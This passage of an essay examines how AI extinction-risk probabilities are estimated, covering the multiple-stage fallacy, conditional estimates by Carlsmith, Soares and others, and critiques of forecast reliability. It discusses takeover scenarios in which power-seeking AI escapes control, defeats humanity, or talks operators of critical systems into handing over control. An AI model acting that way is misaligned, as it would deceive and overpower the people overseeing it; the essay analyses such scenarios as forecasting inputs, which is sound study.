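The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the right probability that all the stages happen, however many there are. If Silver's product was too low, at least one of the probabilities he multiplied was too low.

Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people who suppose the earlier stages have come true don't revise their other beliefs far enough. Silver knew about conditional probability, but in August 2015 he had to imagine both Trump winning up to March and everything he would have learned about Trump and Republican voters by watching it happen.

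A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has to pass six stages, and his chances depend on whether he is a good campaigner, which nobody knows yet. In half of possible worlds he is good and has a 95% chance at every stage. In the other half he is bad and has a 20% chance at every stage. Taken alone, each stage has an average chance of 57.5%, and multiplying the averages gives

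0.575⁶ ≈ 3.6%

But the correct probability of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.20⁶ ≈ 37%

which is ten times as high. Almost all of it comes from the worlds where he is good. The table shows how an ideal forecaster would revise after each success.

| Stage | Chance he is a good campaigner, given the stages passed so far | Chance he passes this stage | Correct running product | Product of the averages |
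|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 96% | 91.8% | 43.3% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 40.8% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 38.7% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 95.0% | 36.8% | 3.6% |

Someone who revises the probabilities of later stages upward, but not by enough, still gets too low an answer. For example, raising the chance to 70% for every stage after the first gives 0.575 × 0.7⁵, or about 9.7%, which is roughly a quarter of the correct answer.

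The model applies to any stages that depend on the same unknown. If q is the chance of passing each stage in a given world, the correct joint probability of passing all six is the average of q⁶ across the worlds, which is never lower than the sixth power of the average q. But Bruce points out that success at one stage of a campaign can also reduce the odds of success at the next. In the AI case, an early accident could frighten governments into acting, making a later, larger disaster less likely. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would then give too high a number.

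In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives another reason to raise the later values. The future usually surprises people, so if the first two stages on a list written in advance come true, its author probably understood something, and the remaining stages deserve more trust. Carlsmith agreed and said he was considering a higher value for premise 5, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it disempowers everyone may overlap more than he had assumed.

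His answer to the general problem was to make the common cause a premise. If Trump's chances mainly depend on whether he is an effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he is, and then the probability that he wins in each case. This works well for the model above, where it gives exactly 37%. It is harder for AI risk, where Carlsmith couldn't find one cause behind all his premises. He saw no obvious connection in the world between how soon advanced AI arrives and how easy it is to align. The best link he could think of was that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general, which would make several premises more likely at once.

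### The cryonics exchange

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman asked whether to pay about $300 a year to have a company freeze his body after death, in the hope that someone would later revive him. He would have paid up to $10,000 a year for certain revival, so $300 was worth paying only if the chance of revival was at least 1 in 33. He listed 31 ways the plan could fail, from botched paperwork to the collapse of society, and gave each a probability.

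With 31 items, small changes in each estimate have a large effect on the result. If each failure had a 10% chance, the plan would work with probability 0.9³¹, or about 1 in 26, and Kaufman would sign up. At 12% each, it would work about 1 time in 53, and he wouldn't. Few people can estimate the chance of something like a future ban on simulating the dead precisely enough to tell 10% from 12%.

Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had noted in a footnote to the original post. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had survived. He had also given a low probability to revival being too expensive, because a world capable of it would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before building the model, so he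 was not looking for reasons to say no.

This answers the charge that he multiplied unconditional probabilities better than the charge that he didn't revise far enough. Kaufman admitted this, calling the difficulty of fully imagining that A, B and C have happened "a real downside" of such models and a reason to take their results less seriously.

Kaufman also defended the method with an example where it works. Companies routinely predict how many customers will complete a series of steps by estimating each step and multiplying, and he says this does much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count how many of the people who reach the payment page go on to pay. Those people have already completed the earlier steps, so the company can measure the conditional probability instead of imagining it. Nobody has such counts for a single nomination or for the arrival of superhuman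 AI.

The cryonics list also shows that people can work through many stages without all reaching the same tiny number. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* gives the results for six people who used an updated version. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65% to about 1 in 1,500, which was Kaufman's. They disagreed most about whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. Kaufman gave a 95% chance that they don't, partly because of a comment by a neuroscientist, while another participant, Ben, gave 33%. Using Ben's value for that one item would have raised Kaufman's total to about 1 in 110. Kaufman's very low result therefore came largely from one strong opinion, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Yudkowsky's next point.

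### Avoiding high values

Yudkowsky also argued that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. If six stages each have a true conditional probability of 90%, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A cautious person who estimates 70% for each stage gets 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Each estimate is 20 percentage points too low, but the product is less than a quarter of the correct value.

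The problem gets worse with more stages. If an outcome is 90% likely, six equally likely stages need a probability of about 98.3% each, and people who have read about overconfidence may be reluctant to write that down. Arbital makes this point with the market on Trump's nomination in late March, when a price of 75% meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without a market to point to, a forecaster who gave these two numbers might have sounded rash.

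Soares puts a number on where this caution leads. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, the answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% was between the two. He then tried the experiment on himself. His three-premise version had given 77%, and when he quickly filled in all six premises he got

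0.85 × 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.00 ≈ 69%

The extra stages lowered the estimate even for someone who was trying to avoid the error. But this was one person's off-the-cuff attempt, and experiments that compare staged with unstaged estimates are better evidence.

Carlsmith's own values range from 40% to 95%, so they don't look like hesitant guesses near 50%. His reviewers used the same six premises and got totals from 0.00002% to above 40%. Someone who strongly believes that the risk is high or low can therefore express that belief in stages. The bias could still lower all of those totals, but the number of stages clearly doesn't determine the answer by itself.

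Using fewer stages, or a single direct estimate, can hide how many things a prediction requires. Carlsmith replied to Soares that each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", meaning the number of separate things that really do have to happen, and that a good set of premises should show all of it and no more. He gave the example of a prediction that, next New Year's Day, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying is obviously right here, and a direct estimate of 1%, chosen because the event seemed "very unlikely", would be far too high. People make a related mistake, called the *conjunction fallacy*, when they judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts. Carlsmith thought that AI risk requires about three things at minimum: AI arrives, making it safe is a serious problem, and people fail to solve it and die.

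### Routes that miss a stage

The full probability of an outcome X is

P(X) = P(X and every stage happens) + P(X and some stage doesn't happen)

The product of the stages gives only the first term, and people often forget the second. In a small example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight Silver had imagined for the sixth. Yudkowsky didn't think the omission had much effect on Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it matter elsewhere. Kaufman considered the objection for cryonics and rejected it. The main alternative to reviving people as computer simulations was to revive their bodies, which he put at under 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.

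A forecaster can easily correct for missing routes by estimating what share of the cases where X happens would pass through every stage, then dividing the product by that share. If only half of AI catastrophes would satisfy all six of Carlsmith's premises, his 5.1% becomes 10.2%. He doubted the omission was this large. Almost any story of an AI takeover includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so those premises exclude little. Apart from systems built without strong incentives, the main exception he could think of was a world where alignment is easy but people bungle it anyway.

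Other people who used Carlsmith's premises made corrections of a similar size. The forecaster Eli Lifland got 30% from the six stages and predicted 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% was about one and a half times the product of his stage estimates. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two raises his total by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Compared with the tenfold error in the campaign model, missed routes seem to be a modest problem for this argument if the question is whether AI systems seize power. They matter much more if the question is whether AI causes a catastrophe by any means, including deliberate use by people.

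### When survival needs the long list

Soares thinks that Carlsmith put the "and" on the wrong side. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. Soares believes that catastrophe is what happens by default, and that survival needs many things to go right. To show how this changes the answer, he offers an example with three requirements for humanity to be alive in 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that handles it competently. A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, so that

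0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%

is the chance of survival, and catastrophe gets 77.5%. Soares says that these aren't his own numbers. His point is that the same modest uncertainty produces a low risk if the list is about catastrophe and a high risk if it is about survival. Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in positive terms, but in that version humanity still needed only one of several things to go well. Soares didn't count this as a second opinion. It was the same calculation subtracted from 100%.

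Lifland's version compares the problem to board games, where good players think about positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, such a position would be one where no one is likely to build a system that takes over, now or later. He thinks a list of steps towards catastrophe leads readers to ask whether some particular system will escape control. He thinks they then forget how many companies and governments could build such a system, and that safety requires all of them to avoid doing so. Carlsmith accepted that this kind of lasting safety was necessary but objected to making a good future the target, because the estimate would then also have to cover misuse, dangers unrelated to AI and futures that are merely disappointing.

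He also had an objection to Soares's three requirements, which is that humanity might not need all of them. Researchers might solve an easy problem in 15 years, or without being especially competent. If *s* is the chance of survival when at least one requirement fails, the total is

0.225 + 0.775 × *s*

The probability of survival rises from 22.5% to 38% if *s* is 20%, and to 61% if *s* is 50%. Soares's example can itself be criticized for missing routes.

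The requirements can also share a cause, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Soares has accepted this about his own, much longer list of things that must go right. He says that adding items can't push his probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He stays pessimistic because he thinks that chance is small. So he and Carlsmith disagree mostly about the world, for instance about whether people would respond well to an early accident, and choosing a different list won't settle that.

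### The mirror error

People who avoid extreme values can also make a risk look too high, if the argument is that any one of many routes would be enough. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If a cautious person doesn't feel able to go below 5% for any route, the result is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

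Common causes have the opposite effect here. If the ten routes are dangerous only in the same few worlds, their risks overlap and the total is lower than the formula gives. If each route has a 10% chance in a tenth of worlds and no chance in the rest, its average chance is still 1%, but the probability that at least one occurs is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which multiplying stages exaggerates the danger. To survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, starting in 2026, humanity has to survive it in each of those years. Someone who knows little about 2093 might estimate a 99% chance of surviving that year, and the same for every other year. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. But if people have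 lived safely alongside superintelligence through 2092, they have probably found a stable arrangement, and their chance of surviving 2093 should be much closer to 100%.

### Checking a staged estimate

Harms was criticising an estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The estimate has five stages and is a good example to practise on. For each stage, the last column gives the probability of catastrophe if that stage and all the earlier ones have happened, calculated from his values for the later stages.

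| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Running product | Implied chance of catastrophe from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% | 2.9% |
| 2. Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% | 9.6% |
| 3. More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% | 32% |
| 4. People don't shut the systems down after near misses | 40% | 3.2% | 80% |
| 5. The systems are able to defeat humanity | 80% | 2.6% | 100% |

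Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, on the grounds that he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier stages. Harms replied that people can believe they are conditioning and still not do it well enough. A reader can test in several ways whether the estimates were conditioned well enough, without knowing what the blogger was thinking.

One way to test a staged estimate is to suppose that its early stages have already happened. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe at each such point. After stage 2, companies have superintelligent agents and the usual training has failed to make them safe, yet the chance of catastrophe is only 9.6%. If that seems far too low, at least one later value is too low. The same test on Silver's forecast gives Trump a 25% chance after he has already passed four stages.

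Merging neighbouring stages tests whether their probabilities are reasonable. A 30% chance of failure at stage 2 and another 30% at stage 3 both look moderate, but together they imply a 91% chance that, if people build these agents, at least one method will align them. Someone who wouldn't say 91% when asked directly should change one of the two values. Splitting a stage also works as a test. If you divide a 70% stage into two equal parts, each needs a probability of about 84%. If you would naturally give each part 70%, your total depends on how many stages you use.

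**Stages can share a cause.** Stages 2 and 3 both depend on how hard alignment is. Suppose it is hard in 40% of worlds, where ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods each fail 60% of the time, and easy in the rest, where each fails 10% of the time. Each then fails in 30% of all worlds, as in the table. But in worlds where ordinary training has already failed, the more sophisticated methods fail half the time, and the total rises from 2.6% to 4.3%. So it matters whether his second 30% describes all worlds or only those where ordinary training has failed. He says the latter, which would imply that he gives the more sophisticated methods a 70% chance of working in worlds where the problem has proved difficult.

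**A list of stages can leave out other routes to disaster.** The 2.6% covers only AI systems that turn against people. Bentham's Bulldog separately gave an 8% chance to disasters in which people misuse AI, about three times the result of his whole chain. Harms adds that humans might gradually lose control to AI systems that outcompete them, or that a single rogue system could win even if most others were aligned.

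A forecaster can check a staged estimate by listing what has to go right for humanity to survive, giving each item a conditional probability, and including the chance of surviving when an item fails. The resulting chance of survival and the original risk estimate should add up to 100%. If one list gives a 3% risk and the other gives 60%, the forecaster has not yet worked out what they believe, and averaging the two numbers won't resolve that. They have to find the stage where the two lists differ, such as how governments would react to a near miss, and decide which version they find more credible.

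## The case that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

A staged estimate can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong, because they only test whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent with one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a good way to show that an estimate of AI extinction is accurate. They object to governments using the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, but not to researchers or companies making such forecasts. They also largely agree with Alexander that a one-off event can have a probability.

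### What could support an estimate

An insurer can defend its 5% estimate by pointing to thousands of similar drivers. Those drivers are its *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. Choosing a class always involves judgment. Before any country had left the eurozone, a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each choice might give a different starting frequency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases are too different from AI to help, because the main unknowns are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

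Even plenty of data might not make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimates the extinction risk from terrorism using a catalogue of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning the chance of an attack killing at least *x* people falls in proportion to a fixed power of *x*. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

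titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the trend then has to hold over a further ten-million-fold range. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over that further range, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of

(10⁷)^1.5 ≈ 30 billion

A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is calculations that use the computing power of the human brain to guess how much human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the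 assumptions behind them much shakier than the asteroid physics. The calculations are also only about when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and which they regard as the best exercise of its kind. Experts and superforecasters spent months explaining their forecasts and trying to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

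| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants also wrote out their reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models behind them, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed. The reasons included speculation that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, and that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

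### Whether a good record would help

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a number but has been right many times before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record justifies this trust when the forecast is about extinction, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind. We wouldn't start preparing for aliens, for example, if someone who is excellent at calling elections said they would land within a year.

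They also argue that ordinary scores hardly register errors about rare events. Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the truth. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two differ only on the 1 in 100 events with a true probability *p* below 1%. On those, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)², which averages out over all events to

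0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck changes the scores by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, would require about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

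This goes too far. In their example, F and G forecast different sets of events, so most of the gap between their scores comes from which events each of them happened to get. If both answer the same questions, they tie on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. By my own arithmetic rather than theirs,

 about 100,000 questions are then enough under either scoring rule, and only about 1,000 of those concern events below 1%. Asking only about rare events is quicker still. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% starts to look too high, since the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

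Researchers could therefore catch someone who habitually says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Catching someone who says 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, which is far less practical. Researchers would still have to assume that a person who is accurate about other rare events is also accurate about AI, and the alien example gives reason to doubt that.

### Reasons to expect inflated numbers

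Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI extinction risk are too high. They argue that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can reasonably fear the change will be bad. They also say that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They expect a slightly different bias among forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many people worried about extinction.

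Modesty can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks that being 99% sure it won't happen would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high. He has treated his ignorance as evidence that the event is fairly likely. Common knowledge limits how wrong a guess at a country's population can be, since everyone knows that no country has 20 billion people. But a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a guess can be too high by any factor.

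One person's mistake can then spread. If a respected researcher guesses 5% for a new danger, others may start from that number or defer to it, and 5% may soon become the moderate position. titotal points out that a first guess of 0.1% might just as easily have become the norm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that the logarithmic score leads a forecaster with a wide range in mind to report the higher end of it. Their reason is that the score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster finds 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible. They get the best expected score by reporting the average, 2.8%, even though three of the four values are lower. But the scoring rule hasn't inflated their estimate, because 2.8% is also their overall probability that the event will happen, and the right number for them to use in a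 decision.

Some biases lower estimates instead. titotal mentions people who assume the future will resemble the present, and people who avoid information that might make them feel doomed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that underestimation is possible but leave it out of their essay because, in their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers, and those people rely on high estimates.

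### Imprecise, uninformative or illegitimate

Critics often treat three claims as one: that the numbers are imprecise, that they carry no information, and that they can't justify coercion. Hardly anyone disputes that they are imprecise. Carlsmith's own range was 0.1% to 40%. How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. If a safety measure is worth adopting when AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the middle half of the tournament's AI experts all gave estimates high enough to justify it, although those estimates differed by a factor of nearly 50. If a harsher measure is worth adopting only when the chance is above 5%, the experts would be divided, and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would be against it.

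To decide on a measure, a government needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the reduction is especially unclear for AI. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so that their products work.

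titotal makes the stronger claim that these estimates are "not informative" and more likely to confuse people than to help them. For an estimate to be informative about AI, it should tend to come out higher if AI really is more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers mostly reflect how much each group worries. One finding that supports them comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A gloomy temperament would produce this pattern, but so would a considered belief that modern societies are fragile, and the correlation can't tell them apart.

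The claim about coercion is different because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that would benefit from open AI models can fairly ask why it has to give them up, and "a forecaster with a good record says 3%" doesn't answer the question. Answering it might take better explanations rather than better calibration. Carlsmith's report partly meets this demand by giving citizens six premises to examine, although they may still reject the values he attached to them.

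High stakes magnify any error in the probability. Someone who multiplies a 1% risk by eight billion lives gets 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any restriction. At 0.01%, the figure is 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to base world-changing decisions on numbers with so little evidence behind them. They want governments to choose policies that are useful across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

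Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because these can be checked often enough to show who forecasts well. They still warn about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, which they thought was too weak a standard to matter much for policy.

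### Uncertainty in both directions

Molly Hickman, who helped to analyse the tournament's data and later worked for Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor commented in their essay that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%.

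Hickman also values numbers because they show how people would react to news. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of a catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because the probability of the attack followed by a catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake is Hickman's, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called each event "very unlikely".

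Hickman's evidence that numerical forecasts are useful is less relevant to extinction. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators still said it wouldn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where forecasters get regular feedback. Hickman also thinks that people who keep being surprised by AI progress should lose credibility on AI risk. That is reasonable if their view of the risk depends on slow progress, but someone can predict progress well and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

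In a comment on the essay, a reader named Englander asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would make things worse. Englander agreed that policies should be useful even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to be useful if it is high, too. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the burden of proof partly answers this, since one can oppose a restriction without claiming that the risk is low. It doesn't support their further claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which they promised to argue for in a later essay.

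Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that the same unreliability calls for more caution. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, by Avital Morris with the Forecasting Research Institute (2023), describes their argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. A commenter objected that the errors probably aren't symmetrical. People rarely think about chances as small as one in a hundred million, so they are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse.

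The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade" that is no use against rare disasters. Tetlock and other forecasting researchers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* with the same question Hickman later raised, asking whether Taleb's side could justify extreme precautions without tacitly judging how probable those disasters are. A government that bans a technology because nobody can rule out a catastrophe still has to decide which unlikely catastrophes to take seriously.

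Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence. A reader responded with a case in which we have very reliable evidence that aliens will arrive in 20 years but know nothing about what they want. We would still prepare, despite having no reference class and no theory. This fits AI better than the first example if superhuman systems are close to certain to arrive, but not if they are speculative. Forecasts like the Metaculus median of 2032 for transformative AI make the second example more apt than it was in 2024, but it doesn't help a government decide which preparations to make.

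### Changing the answer format

All of this assumes that people have a credence and that a survey can measure it. An experiment alongside the tournament casts doubt on this assumption, at least for the general public. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute explain that the institute also put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, most of them from the UK and US, who answered in percentages.

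In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1 in 300,000 chance). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". titotal quotes the results from the tournament report.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
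| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

titotal's own summary compares the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which are answers to different questions. In a world of eight billion people, the two answers about AI imply 160 million and about 270 expected deaths. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of 775 or more, the square root of the 600,000-fold difference between them.

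titotal's explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards a number that people have just seen. In a well-known experiment, people who saw a roulette wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The lightning example could have pulled answers down in a similar way, and "1 in X" may also remind people of lotteries.

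The percentage format could just as easily have raised people's answers. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 100, so someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it feels very low. To answer 1 in 30 million, they would have to write 0.0000033%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the public actually believes the tiny number. Many respondents may have had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, and no particular number in mind until they saw the answer format.

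The follow-up also changed both the answer format and the examples at once. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing them separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing very unlikely events, such as a 0.00001% chance that a newborn becomes US president. Another group would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing ordinary events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The commenter expected the examples to matter more, while a second commenter expected the format to have a large effect even without the examples.

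The institute didn't try the second format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters, and no later test on them seems to have been published. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought these groups would be less affected, because many of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. In 2023, Morris announced plans to test whether top forecasters estimate tiny probabilities consistently, and whether their estimates are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth.

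The experts may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven, and four of them were 5%. One participant suspected that people treated Carlsmith's estimate and a similar one of 10% as the pessimistic extreme and didn't want to go higher. But the superforecasters had the same material, and their median was 0.38%, so the list can't explain everyone's answers.

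*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports, however, that four months of discussion among the participants, with rewards for good arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. People can firmly believe that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't, without having a precise probability in mind.

### When a vote share became a probability

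Researchers can also misdescribe an answer that respondents gave carefully. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. The rapid scenario included AI that writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

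The survey hadn't asked for those probabilities. It asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Two experts can give the same answer to this question and disagree completely about the probability:

- One is sure that the panel will be split, with 23% choosing the rapid scenario and most of the rest choosing a slower one. This expert gives no chance to a majority for "rapid".
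- The other is sure that the panel will be unanimous, and gives a 23% chance to everyone choosing "rapid". The average share over all the possibilities is again 23%.

The difference is like that between predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The original wording also dropped the phrase about the best match, which matters because a panellist can choose the rapid scenario as the closest option even if AI hasn't done everything in its description.

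Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out both problems in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report and its announcement. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The phrase "23% chance" still appeared in an automated summary below the corrected announcement.

The correction matters to anyone who wants to combine the panel's later risk figures for rapid and slow progress into one, because that requires the probability of each scenario. The 23% for the rapid scenario is a predicted vote share, though it looks like a probability, and nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from their predicted vote shares alone.

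### Who agreed to answer

The tournament's superforecasters had earned that title by being accurate on short-range questions. The experts were volunteers. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. The institute warned that these experts weren't representative of their fields.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Since many people in that movement worry about extinction, some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may come from who was recruited, though it is hard to say how much. People may attend meetups because they are already worried, or they may have become worried by studying the subject, in which case leaving them out would remove some of the best-informed respondents. The figures also count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion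 about forecasters, because the superforecasters had much weaker ties to the movement than the experts.

The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is much more unusual for a busy academic than for a hobbyist forecaster. The experts who stayed might then be unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI. Nobody tested this, though giving both groups a personality questionnaire would have been a simple way to start.

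Larger surveys have a similar problem with people who don't reply. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey responded, and 26% of those in the final sample gave at least a 25% chance to the worst outcomes. If researchers with such high estimates were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be

(0.26 / 2) / (0.26 / 2 + 0.74) ≈ 15%

A bias of that size would be serious, but about one researcher in seven would still give extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of at least 25%.

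## Does splitting a question into stages improve the answer?

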